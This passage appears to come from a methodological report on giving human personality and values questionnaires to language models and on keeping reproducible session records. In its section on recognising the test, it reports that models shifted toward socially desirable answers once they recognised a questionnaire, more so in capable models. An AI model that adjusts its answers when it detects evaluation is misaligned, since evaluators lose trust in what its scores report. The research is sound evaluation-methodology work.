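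When answers from repeated runs of one model don't fall into six traits, this is weaker evidence against personality questionnaires than it seems. The runs aren't separate participants, and the six traits describe how people differ from each other, so one person's repeated answers probably wouldn't fall into them either.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play 100 different characters to create more variation. None of the models reproduced the five-trait structure found in people. But playing a character, such as a vegan who practises yoga, is a different task from describing oneself, so the result partly reflects how well these old models could act.

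### Agreeing with opposite statements

Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent, which avoided made-up subjects. Each model received the 300 items of a personality questionnaire in the same wording that 20,993 people had seen, with a new conversation for every item. The questionnaire measures neuroticism with items like "I worry about things" and reversed items like "I keep my cool", so a worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

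People who agreed more with the worried statements tended to agree less with the calm ones, with a correlation of −0.82 between their average answers to the two kinds of item. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so agreement with both kinds tended to rise together.

Meyer and colleagues explain this by adding a response bias b, a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item says. If m is the middle of the scale, a subject's average answers are

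normal items: θ + b

reversed items: 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If the two kinds of item are equally good measures and ρ is the correlation between the averages, the bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between subjects. For neuroticism, that share is 84% among models and 9% among people. Across all five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% among models and from 9% to 16% among people.

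These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's score is bias. If companies train their models to have similar personalities, the models will differ little in the trait, and even a moderate bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. The sample was also mostly open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, did better. Their bias matched a typical person's on two of the five traits and was about twice as large on two others.

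Reversed items also make it possible to remove the bias. If a share p of the items is reversed and scored backwards, the average score is

(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The neuroticism scale has 27 reversed items out of 60, so only a tenth of the bias remains in the score, whereas all of it would remain on a questionnaire without reversed items.

Removing the bias doesn't guarantee that the remaining scores measure anything, though. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for all 300 items. On a perfectly balanced questionnaire, such a model would score exactly in the middle. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that the averages for people in one large sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a model that ignored the questions would score like an ordinary person.

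Cronbach's alpha, the usual check for reliability, doesn't catch this problem either. It is high when a subject's answers to different items are correlated. Across 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk, Meyer and colleagues got values of 0.85 to 0.96 for models when few or no items were reversed, which would normally count as good. When half the items were reversed, the answers were barely correlated. Alpha was therefore highest on the questionnaires that the bias distorted most.

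### Whether answers predict behaviour

A questionnaire could have a strange structure in models and still be useful if it predicted their behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then looked at how the models behaved in related tasks.

Jung and colleagues first tested reliability. When they reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as the 144 people who took both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86%. Earlier research suggests that reversing the options hardly affects people, but Jung and colleagues didn't test this on their own participants.

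As in people, scores on some of the tests were correlated across the models. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, and two other expected correlations appeared, at 0.43 and −0.37. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because with 17 models, an observed correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.78.

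The researchers compared the models' test scores with their behaviour. To measure sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and counted the stereotypical words. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical. To measure morality, they had the models give advice on dilemmas. The correlations between test scores and behaviour were at best weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with better test scores tended to behave worse.

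The behavioural measures also have problems. The list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman gets a higher count than an otherwise identical letter about a man. This probably raised every model's sexism score. The scores run only from 1.42 to 1.75, so differences in how often models used pronouns could also have changed their ranking.

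The housing task partly measures knowledge. Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, showed almost no difference between white and Black users (0.01), while Qwen 2.5 72B showed the largest (3.21). A model can't steer anyone towards poor neighbourhoods if it can't identify them. Large models are probably also better at identifying which questionnaire answers sound acceptable, and these two effects could produce the negative correlation. Even then, somebody who relied on the questionnaire score would still pick the wrong model.

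Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tied the behaviour more closely to the questionnaire. Their method, STAR, turns questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into recommendations. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" becomes a recommendation to do so. A language model then writes situations in which a user asks for advice and has two options, one that follows the recommendation and one that goes against it. Three people checked each situation, and 2,262 remained. For each of these, ten people chose the option they thought was better, and 25 models gave advice in free text.

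The models' self-descriptions poorly predicted their advice. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the situations used for this comparison. The researchers used only situations on which people disagreed, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't hide a model's own tendency.

Models' advice also varied much less than people's choices. Where people split evenly, a model asked 20 times gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. Repeated runs of one model aren't comparable with ten different people, but Taubenfeld and colleagues also took one answer from each of ten models from different families. These models still agreed more than 83% of the time.

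Agreement here means the share of subjects who chose the more popular option, so ten people choosing at random would average 62%, not 50%. The five-five splits among the ten people are also partly due to chance, and another ten people would often split less evenly. The real difference is therefore smaller than the gap between 83% and 50%, but it is probably still considerable. Part of it may come from the instructions, since models had to commit to a single course of action in advice to a user, while people only chose the better option.

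### Three questions that may change their meaning

The wallet question presupposes a body that can walk down a street and a life in which 200 pounds would be useful. A person can imagine being there and knows roughly what they would give up by returning the wallet. A text model can describe what somebody would do, predict what people usually say, or explain that it can't find wallets. If it says "I'd hand it in", the tester doesn't know whether it is describing what somebody would do or predicting what people usually say. Meyer and colleagues have the same worry about items such as "I like to go to parties".

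Even between models, the same question may not measure the same thing. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared 50 models on 45 questionnaires and found that they differed mainly along one dimension, which was associated with items about having an inner life and items with a socially desirable answer. A model's anxiety score might therefore depend more on whether its developer trained it to deny having feelings than on how it behaves under pressure.

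Answering a question can also require more certainty than the material supports. Strachan and colleagues reported an example in 2024, after giving GPT-4 a test about faux pas. In a similar story, invented here as an illustration, a man at a party complains about the awful music to the woman who chose it. The tester asks whether he knew she had chosen it. The story doesn't say, but most people will answer that he didn't. GPT-4 did badly on the original questions but well when asked which reading was more likely. The original wording evidently measured willingness to commit to an answer as well as social understanding, so the need to commit was an auxiliary task demand.

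Under the new wording, a model that always answered "he probably didn't know" would pass without understanding anything, so some stories must be about people who did know. Human participants should also get the new wording, because it may make the test easier for them too. In the wallet script, the same reluctance to commit might produce the answer "it depends whether there's an address", which is sensible but hard to place on a scale of honesty.

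A published question may also be in a model's training data, perhaps along with the scoring key and articles about what the answers mean. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a concern from Han and colleagues that personality scores may reflect memorised questionnaires. There is some indirect evidence for this in Meyer and colleagues' study, where models' profiles were more stable on personality scales than on risk scales. The researchers suggest that training data probably contain more about personality tests.

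Memorised wording can't fully explain models' results. Models gave largely the same answers to Jung and colleagues' newly written items as to the originals, although a model could still recognise a famous question in a new form. Peereboom and colleagues' questionnaire on dark traits came out in December 2021, after the stated end of the training data for two of their models, and its results were no more human-like than those of the older questionnaire. New items may reduce errors from memorisation without making models' answers mean the same thing as people's.

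### Recognising the test

People in experiments try to work out what the experiment is for. The psychologist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that they use whatever clues they can find and often behave as they think a good participant should. Someone who reads the wallet question on a university's web page can easily guess that it is about honesty.

Models can also answer differently when they recognise a questionnaire as a test. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave more socially desirable answers as they saw more items from a personality test. The shift reached 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models. If scores were normally distributed, this would move an average person above 88% of the population. The finding suggests that seeing several items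 together makes the test's purpose easier to recognise.

Reversed items don't solve this problem. Somebody who wants to seem calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", just as a calm person would. In Meyer and colleagues' formula, the effect of wanting to seem calm becomes part of the trait.

Meyer and colleagues gave each item in a new conversation, which leaves a model with fewer clues for recognising the test. But people answer the whole questionnaire in one sitting. Putting every item into one conversation matches this, but makes the model more likely to recognise the test.

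Identical wording doesn't ensure that people and models are equally likely to recognise a test, because recognition depends on what they already know. Most people have never seen the wallet script, while a model may have read hundreds of similar dilemmas and discussions of them. People are used to web surveys that ask them to reply with one number, but a model may see that instruction mostly in tests. Human participants, however, have all signed a consent form and know they are in a study, whereas a model may take the same text for a user's question.

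The resulting error depends on how often each group recognises the purpose and how much this changes its answers. If recognition adds 2 points to the wallet score in both groups, and 20% of people and 80% of model sessions recognise that the script is about honesty, the average score rises by 0.4 points for people and 1.6 for the model. This creates a false gap of 1.2 points.

Subtracting one stage from the other may not remove the effect of recognition. The question about a rich owner is a strong clue, so recognition might rise from 20% to 70% among people but only from 80% to 90% in the model. That would add 1 point to people's stage 2 average and 0.2 to the model's, making people's drop look 0.8 points smaller, relative to the model's, than it is.

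A tester can ask both groups at the end what they think the study was about. This takes little effort, but the question may prompt subjects to think of a purpose that hadn't occurred to them earlier, and their replies don't show whether guessing the purpose changed any answers. A better way to test for that is to tell a random half of each group beforehand that the study is about honesty. If this raises people's scores by 2 points but hardly affects the model's, the model may have guessed the purpose already, or knowing the purpose may not affect its answers. The guesses of the half who weren't told can help distinguish these explanations.

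### What a tester can do about it

The tester could write a new item of the same form, for example by replacing the wallet with an envelope of concert tickets left on a train. A model is less likely to repeat a memorised answer to the new item, but the item still describes a situation that a text model can't be in. New participants also have to answer it, because the existing human results are for the wallet item. Yost and colleagues had experts write 20 scenarios for police officers, then used a language model to vary them. Scores from these scenarios predicted results on other tests, but the work relied mainly on one small model playing invented officers, so it provides little evidence about how models and people compare. Once published, new items can also end up in the training data of later models.

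A question about what someone would do with a lost wallet could be adapted to measure advice instead of conduct: "A friend finds a wallet with 200 pounds in an empty street and asks you what to do." Both people and models can answer this without imagining a life they don't have. But people may well be stricter with their friends than with themselves. Giving some people the original question and others the adapted one would show how large this difference is for people, but not for models. Many items can't be adapted. Taubenfeld and colleagues could use only 155 of their 260 statements, because items like "I sweat when anxious" have no equivalent in advice.

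Checking a translated question on people doesn't show that it works the same way in models. *AIPsychoBench* (2025), which tests models in eight languages, notes that people who speak several languages usually get consistent results on the same questionnaire in each. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models' scores differed by 5% to 20% between translated versions of the same item. A tester who adapts or translates an item should therefore compare the old and new versions separately in people and in models.

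A researcher who compares the drop between stages doesn't need equal intercepts, as model A showed. The loadings must still be equal, which they weren't for model C, and the intercepts must not change between the stages. If the tester adds that the owner is poor, a model that starts at 9 out of 10 can rise by only one point, while people who start at 7 can rise by three. Comparing drops takes almost no extra work, since the script already has two stages, and it removes one of the most likely errors.

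Reversing the scale for half the subjects in each group also takes little effort. One half could rate how likely they are to return the wallet, and the other half how likely they are to keep it. If a model appears much more honest in one version than in the other, the scale is responsible for much of its score. Meyer and colleagues propose a related method that changes only the direction of the answer scale, and only on half the items. They note that nobody has tested it yet, but that reversing the scale on every item does not help.

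Testers could check whether answers to the wallet question predict behaviour. A model that handles refunds could receive 200 pounds by mistake, and the tester could see whether it reports the error. People could do the same job for an afternoon. If the answers predicted behaviour equally well in both groups, that would be the most convincing evidence that the question measures something similar in both. This is also by far the most expensive remedy, and it needs many subjects in each group. The refund task may differ for the two groups, because a person can spend 200 pounds. Jung and colleagues' letters and neighbourhoods show how easily a behavioural measure can go wrong.

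### The case against using human tests at all

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues think researchers should stop interpreting models' results on human tests as measurements of human traits. They compare this practice to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Psychologists chose the items of a personality test based on how people's answers vary, and they derived the traits themselves from observing people with bodies and social lives. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues think whoever transfers a test is responsible for showing that it still measures the same thing, and that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI.

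They also argue that similar averages are weak evidence of a shared trait, since many careless ways of answering produce an average near the middle. If the averages differ, the researcher can say that the model has a different personality, so neither result really tests whether the questions measure the same trait in models and people.

A defender of human tests can accept most of this and still put the wallet question to both groups. A result such as "60% of people and 90% of this model's sessions said they would return the wallet" describes only their answers, so it can be true whether or not the model has anything like honesty. It can also be useful to someone who wants to use a model in place of survey participants, because they need to ask both the same question to find out whether the answers match. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues themselves accept that comparing people and models on human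 tests can offer insights into what models can do.

Anyone designing tests for AI would still have to decide whether a model counts as an individual or a population, and which models make up a representative sample. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues list both as open questions. A trait defined only for models also could not be used to compare them with people.

The objection is much stronger against a headline that calls the model more honest than people, because that claim requires models and people to share a trait, and the evidence from questionnaires gives little reason to assume they do. But a researcher who reports only the answers also leaves out something important, because most people who ask a model about a wallet want to know what it would do with somebody else's money.

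## Session records and what they allow others to check

If a comparison of people and models supports claims only about their answers, readers should at least be able to check those answers. A session record stores what the tester showed, the settings used, and the responses. Later researchers could find Milgram's departures from his script only because the tapes had survived. If a tester keeps only a spreadsheet of scores, others cannot check for similar departures.

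### Re-analysis, re-runs and replication

Researchers who call a study reproducible may mean that others can re-analyse it, re-run it or replicate it. Re-analysis means scoring or analysing the original answers again. A re-run means repeating the procedure with the same script and settings and, if possible, the same model. Replication means looking for the same result with new people, other models or new wordings.

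A re-analysis can use only what the session record contains. Suppose a critic thinks the scorer was too generous to people who said they would hand in a wallet they found but keep a small reward. If the record contains the full text of the answers, she can score them all again, even if the model no longer exists, and see whether the gap between people and the model remains. If it contains only the scores, she can check the arithmetic but not whether the answers were scored fairly.

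To re-run a study, a researcher needs the session record and access to the subjects. She can in principle test the same model again, but she has to recruit new people in the same way, and they may differ by chance from the original participants.

A record also helps in a replication, because it shows exactly what the second researcher is changing. Without the original wording, she can't tell whether a different result comes from the new participants or from words she altered by accident.

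A result may pass some of these tests and fail others. In the invented example about wording, the model returned the wallet in 75% of sessions under wording A and 35% under wording B. A re-analysis of the wording A result might give 75% again, and a re-run might give 74%, but neither would show that wording B reverses the comparison with people.

### What to keep from a model session

A record should let somebody who wasn't there reconstruct the session. For a model, that requires:

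- The exact messages in order, including the system prompt and any history that the software resent. A template isn't enough, because the software may have filled it in wrongly.
- The model's full version name, the provider and the date.
- The sampling settings as numbers: temperature, any limit on which tokens the software may draw, maximum answer length, random seed and reasoning effort.
- The versions of the harness and tools. The list of changes to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a fix for blank answer options that shifted the letters of the other options. Anyone who discovers such a fault can work out which results it affected only if the records name the version.
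- The raw output before scoring, with the model's reasoning where the interface returns it.
- Every error and retry, including the answers that the software rejected. As the retries in the obedience experiment showed, repeated attempts can turn refusals into apparent compliance.
- The version of the scoring rule and the identity of the scorer. If the scorer is a model, its own version, settings and prompt belong in the record too.

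### What to keep from a human session

For human participants, the equivalent of the exact messages sent to a model is whatever appeared on the screen. The script version alone doesn't establish what a participant saw, because a phone may show stage 2 without the stage 1 text that a laptop would keep in view. The record should also include the information sheet and consent page, since the participant read these before answering.

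Timings show how long each stage stayed on the screen. An answer after two seconds probably came from somebody who hadn't read the question. If an examiner ran the session, the record needs a code for that person, because examiners differ and make mistakes. It also needs a note of any departure from the script, such as an improvised explanation. Researchers should keep excluded sessions with the reason for each exclusion, so that others can test whether the exclusion rule changed the result.

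Consent limits what researchers may share. A participant may have agreed to the publication of scores but not of free text, which can identify its writer ("I found one outside our village school last year"). The researchers could then publish the model's full responses but only the participants' scores, so a critic could re-score only the model. Researchers can avoid this by asking participants before testing begins for permission to share their text, or by letting other researchers read it under a confidentiality agreement.

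These are two invented records for the wallet script, shortened and without the follow-ups:

| | Model session 417 | Participant session 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Version 1.2, wording 4 | Version 1.2, wording 4 |
| Subject | Full model name, provider | Online panel, paid 2 pounds |
| Started | 12 March, 14:02 | 14 March, 19:31 |
| Conditions | Temperature 1, limit of 300 tokens, no tools, reasoning kept between stages | Phone, stage 1 answer stayed on screen, no back button |
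| Other text shown | System prompt 2 | Information sheet 3, consent page 2 |
| Stage 1 answer | "I'd take it to the nearest police station." | "hand it in I suppose" |
| Stage 2 answer | "I'd still take it to the police." | "same, but I'd be tempted" |
| Time per answer | 2 s, 1 s | 21 s, 48 s |
| Errors and departures | First stage 2 request timed out, software resent it | Connection dropped for 4 minutes before stage 2 |
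| Scores | 8 and 8, rater 2, rule 3 | 7 and 6, rater 2, rule 3 |
| Sharing | Everything | Scores and timings only |

Because of the last row, a public version of this table would have to leave out the participant's two answers. The four-minute interruption might explain the small drop in the participant's score, or might be unrelated. With a few hundred such records, a researcher could compare interrupted sessions with the rest.

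### Why the same prompt can give different output

The same prompt often produces different text on different runs, even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, traces these differences to rounding.

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the order in which they add those numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

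The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and for speed its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. This slightly changes the rounding errors, and therefore the probabilities of the next token. The change rarely matters when one token is much more probable than the others, but when two are almost equally probable, it can reverse their order. The model's later text then follows from a different token.

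Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

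Hardware and batch size can change a model's accuracy as well as its phrasing. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common low-precision number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which is fewer than three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With a more precise format, the variation almost disappeared.

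Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to how the chip schedules parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result. Its 1,000 identical texts are strong evidence for its own explanation, at least on a fixed machine. Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't conflict with that explanation, since they also varied the batch size.

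The fix slows text generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the usual software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, and the fastest fixed version took 42 seconds, or 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later implementation. This implementation also lets testers set a random seed for each request, so they can repeat a session exactly even at a temperature above zero.

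Testers who run the model themselves can use such fixes. Those who use a company's hosted model normally can't choose the batch size or find out what it was, so their records won't include it. A short answer to the wallet question is less likely to be affected than a thousand tokens about Feynman, unless the model reasons at length first. It is sensible to run several sessions even at temperature zero and report how much they differ.

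### Ten identical prompts

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured how often repeated answers differ in ordinary use. They took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each was true. They did this with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and again with GPT-5 mini in 2025.

| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
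| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues call the consistency poor because more than a quarter of the hypotheses received at least one wrong answer. But in 2025, about half of those hypotheses got the same wrong answer every time, which is inaccurate but consistent. GPT-5 mini changed its answer on 13.2% of the hypotheses.

That figure also depends on the number of repetitions. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question 98% of the time. The chance that ten independent answers won't all agree is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 0.02¹⁰, or about 18%. With a hundred answers it would be about 87%, although the model is no less consistent. A reader who had the individual answers could calculate a measure that doesn't depend on the number of repetitions, such as how often two answers to the same question differ.

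The article's procedure section gives neither the prompt text nor the sampling settings, so readers can't re-run the test from that description alone or tell how much of the variation came from deliberate sampling.

### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Many providers offer both a general model name and dated versions. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, give the example of "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", which different sources may use for the same model. The general name may later refer to a different model, so a record that contains only "gpt-4" doesn't identify the model tested, and a brand name is even less specific. *Jagged competencies* reports significant differences in reliability between ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, which were given the same prompts about the same documents over fifteen weeks. In a study that long, a tester needs to record the version behind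 every answer, or they could mistake the effect of a new release for inconsistency in a single model.

A tester who suspects that a model has changed can re-run the script, but has to allow for chance. If the model returned the wallet in 90 of 100 sessions last year and does so in 82 of 100 now, the difference of 8 points has a standard error of about 5 and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 sessions each time, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and a difference of 8 would be clear evidence that something had changed. The session records might then help to find the cause. If they show the same script, settings and harness both times, the provider has probably altered the model or the software around it.

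Once a provider withdraws a model version, nobody outside the company can re-run the study on it. Researchers can still re-analyse the recorded answers. They can also give the same script to a successor model, but that is a replication with a different subject, so the original result may still have been correct even if the new one differs.

If a model's developer publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can keep a copy and retest it unchanged later. A comparison of mainly hosted models could include one such model, tested with the same harness. If its results are the same two years later, the procedure still works, and a changed result for a hosted model is more likely to come from a change in that model.

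### A fixed protocol with a record for every item

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much of this is practical. The study gave nine hosted models seven questionnaires with 157 items in total, five times in each of Chinese and English, for a planned total of 14,130 questions.

The protocol specifies most of what the list above requires. One system message contains the general rules, and the user's message contains the item, its answer options and the specific instructions. The software sends each item as a separate request with no conversation history and limits answers to 32 tokens. For every request, it stores the raw output with the model identifier, language, questionnaire, item number and run number. Shao and colleagues have released their code and the raw results for both versions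 of their instructions.

They also set a retry rule in advance. If a model refuses, says an item doesn't apply or gives an unusable answer, the software sends the item again, up to five attempts in total, and keeps the first valid answer. If no attempt produces a valid answer, the item counts as unanswered. The models left 13.3% of items unanswered, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

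Shao and colleagues state that these rates depend on the retry rule. If a model refuses an item on half of attempts, independently each time, allowing five attempts reduces its apparent refusal rate to about 3%. The software kept the output of every attempt, so anyone can calculate the refusal rate for first attempts without running the models again.

The protocol leaves temperature and the other sampling settings at each provider's default, so if a provider changes its default, a later researcher who follows the same instructions will run a different test. The dates are a bigger problem. The researchers tested their main instructions from 10 to 17 April and an alternative version from 25 to 28 June. They acknowledge that any difference in results could come from the new wording or from changes to the models in between. Repeating even part of the April version in June would have helped to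 separate the two.

The stored answers may also help a tester check whether a hosted model has changed, by comparing new answers with old ones. A classifier trained on four runs could tell, with about 84% accuracy, which of the nine models had produced the fifth, which suggests that the models' answers are distinctive. Shao and colleagues didn't test this use, and a small update might well go unnoticed.

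### Logging tools and reporting standards

Testers can build such records from the logs that Inspect writes for every task it runs. According to UK AISI's *Eval Logs*, each log holds the task, model, creation time and generation settings, the input, output, target answer and score for every sample, and any errors. Testers can rescore old answers without calling the model again. A command described in UK AISI's *inspect log* extracts a finished run's configuration, which is useful for repeating the run.

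UK AISI explains that, to save space, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. A tester who wants to confirm the exact text behind every answer has to change this default. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* also describes an option to score samples that ended in an error. It applies only after the last retry, so earlier failed attempts don't affect the result. Anyone comparing two studies needs to know whether both used this option.

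Inspect can also record people to a limited extent. Its "human agent" lets a person carry out computing tasks so that researchers can compare people with models. This suits a programmer at a terminal better than a participant using a phone to read about a wallet. The log's main fields also don't cover recruitment, pay or consent.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks authors to publish the exact model version, the safety measures active during testing, the techniques used to get the best answers, the number of runs and the grading method. Its requirements for human participants are unusually detailed. A report should describe who they were, how the researchers recruited them, how their test differed from the model's and how the researchers obtained the participants' best performance. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a bad test can meet every criterion if its report describes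 it fully.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to company reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly satisfied somewhere in the three reports. No report satisfied the other seven, which include giving an example question and describing in full how the company obtained the model's answers. All three reports predate the standard. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so other reports at the time probably met fewer of the criteria.

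One of their examples compares OpenAI's o3 with its predecessor, o1, on a virology test. OpenAI reported that both scored 59% when they had to pick a single answer. When the test's developer required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference the easier format had hidden. The available human scores came from the harder format, so comparing them with the 59% would make people look worse than they are. Readers can notice this mismatch only if the records for both people and models include the answer format.

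*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each model, listing the languages and types of input tested and, for each ability, the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score. The summary is easy to read, but it contains no individual answers that others could re-score. The template has no fields for human participants, so it couldn't document a comparison with people.

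Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards* are a much larger system that automatically gathers existing results. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to re-run the evaluation was missing, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

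For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so outsiders had rarely confirmed them. In about half of the groups of results that came from several organisations, the results differed by more than the 5% threshold set by Reuel and colleagues. Missing settings make it hard to find out why.

Their framework includes human subjects and ethics among the things an evaluator should document. But the system fills its cards from model run data and benchmark descriptions, which are unlikely to include what a participant saw or how long they took. Anyone comparing people with models will therefore have to keep separate records for the human participants, and should use the same session numbers and script versions for both.

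### What a complete record can't do

Good records make a study reproducible in the sense that others can re-analyse its data. With the messages and raw answers, outsiders can find a missing stage 1, apply a stricter scoring rule or count refusals differently. The original researchers can't easily dispute what the files contain.

It is only partly true of re-runs. The record stops at the provider's interface, so it doesn't show the batch size, a filter that acted on the question before the model received it, or reasoning that the company keeps hidden. No amount of documentation brings back a withdrawn model either. (The same is true of people, of course. Nobody can re-run Rugg's survey on the Americans of 1941, and psychologists have always relied on replication instead.)

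An accurate record can also mislead. If a researcher tries ten wordings and publishes accurate records of only the one with the largest gap between models and people, a re-run will probably confirm the gap. The remedy is to deposit the script and analysis plan publicly before testing begins, and to keep records of the pilot sessions. Readers can then compare what the researcher planned with what she reported.

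Session records help least with validity, because they can make an answer reproducible but cannot fix a poor question. Five of the models tested by Meyer and colleagues gave the same number for all 300 personality items. Anyone with the right settings could presumably repeat those sessions, but the answers would still not measure how neurotic the models are. Records do make the problem easier to notice, because a reader who sees 300 identical answers will be more suspicious than one who sees only five average scores.

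### Publishing the script

Other researchers need the full script to judge its wording or re-run a study. But publishing the script, or transcripts that contain its questions, may add those questions to the training data of later models.

There are several ways to release part of the material. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing at least one example question even from a private test, with dangerous details removed where necessary, so that readers can see what kind of test it is without seeing most of it. When details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer have to rely on the company alone.

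One example isn't enough to compare people and models, because a small change of wording can affect them differently. A researcher with ten wordings of the wallet script could publish five and give the other five to qualified researchers on request. She could also post a digital fingerprint of the unpublished files, a short code that would change if anybody edited them, so that others can check that the script stayed the same.

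Splitting the wordings also provides a test for exposure. If today's models answer both halves similarly, but a later model looks much more honest on the published half than on the hidden one, the later model has probably learned something from the publication. If it does equally well on both, the result is harder to interpret, because a model may recognise the dilemma in any wording. Sending the hidden half to a hosted model also puts it on the provider's servers, so the tester should check whether the provider is allowed to train on it.

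Secrecy is easier to justify for an ability test with an answer key, since a leaked key can make the scores meaningless. The wallet script is short, and models have probably already read many stories like it. Withholding all of it would protect very little and would prevent critics from checking the wording, the part of the study most likely to need checking.
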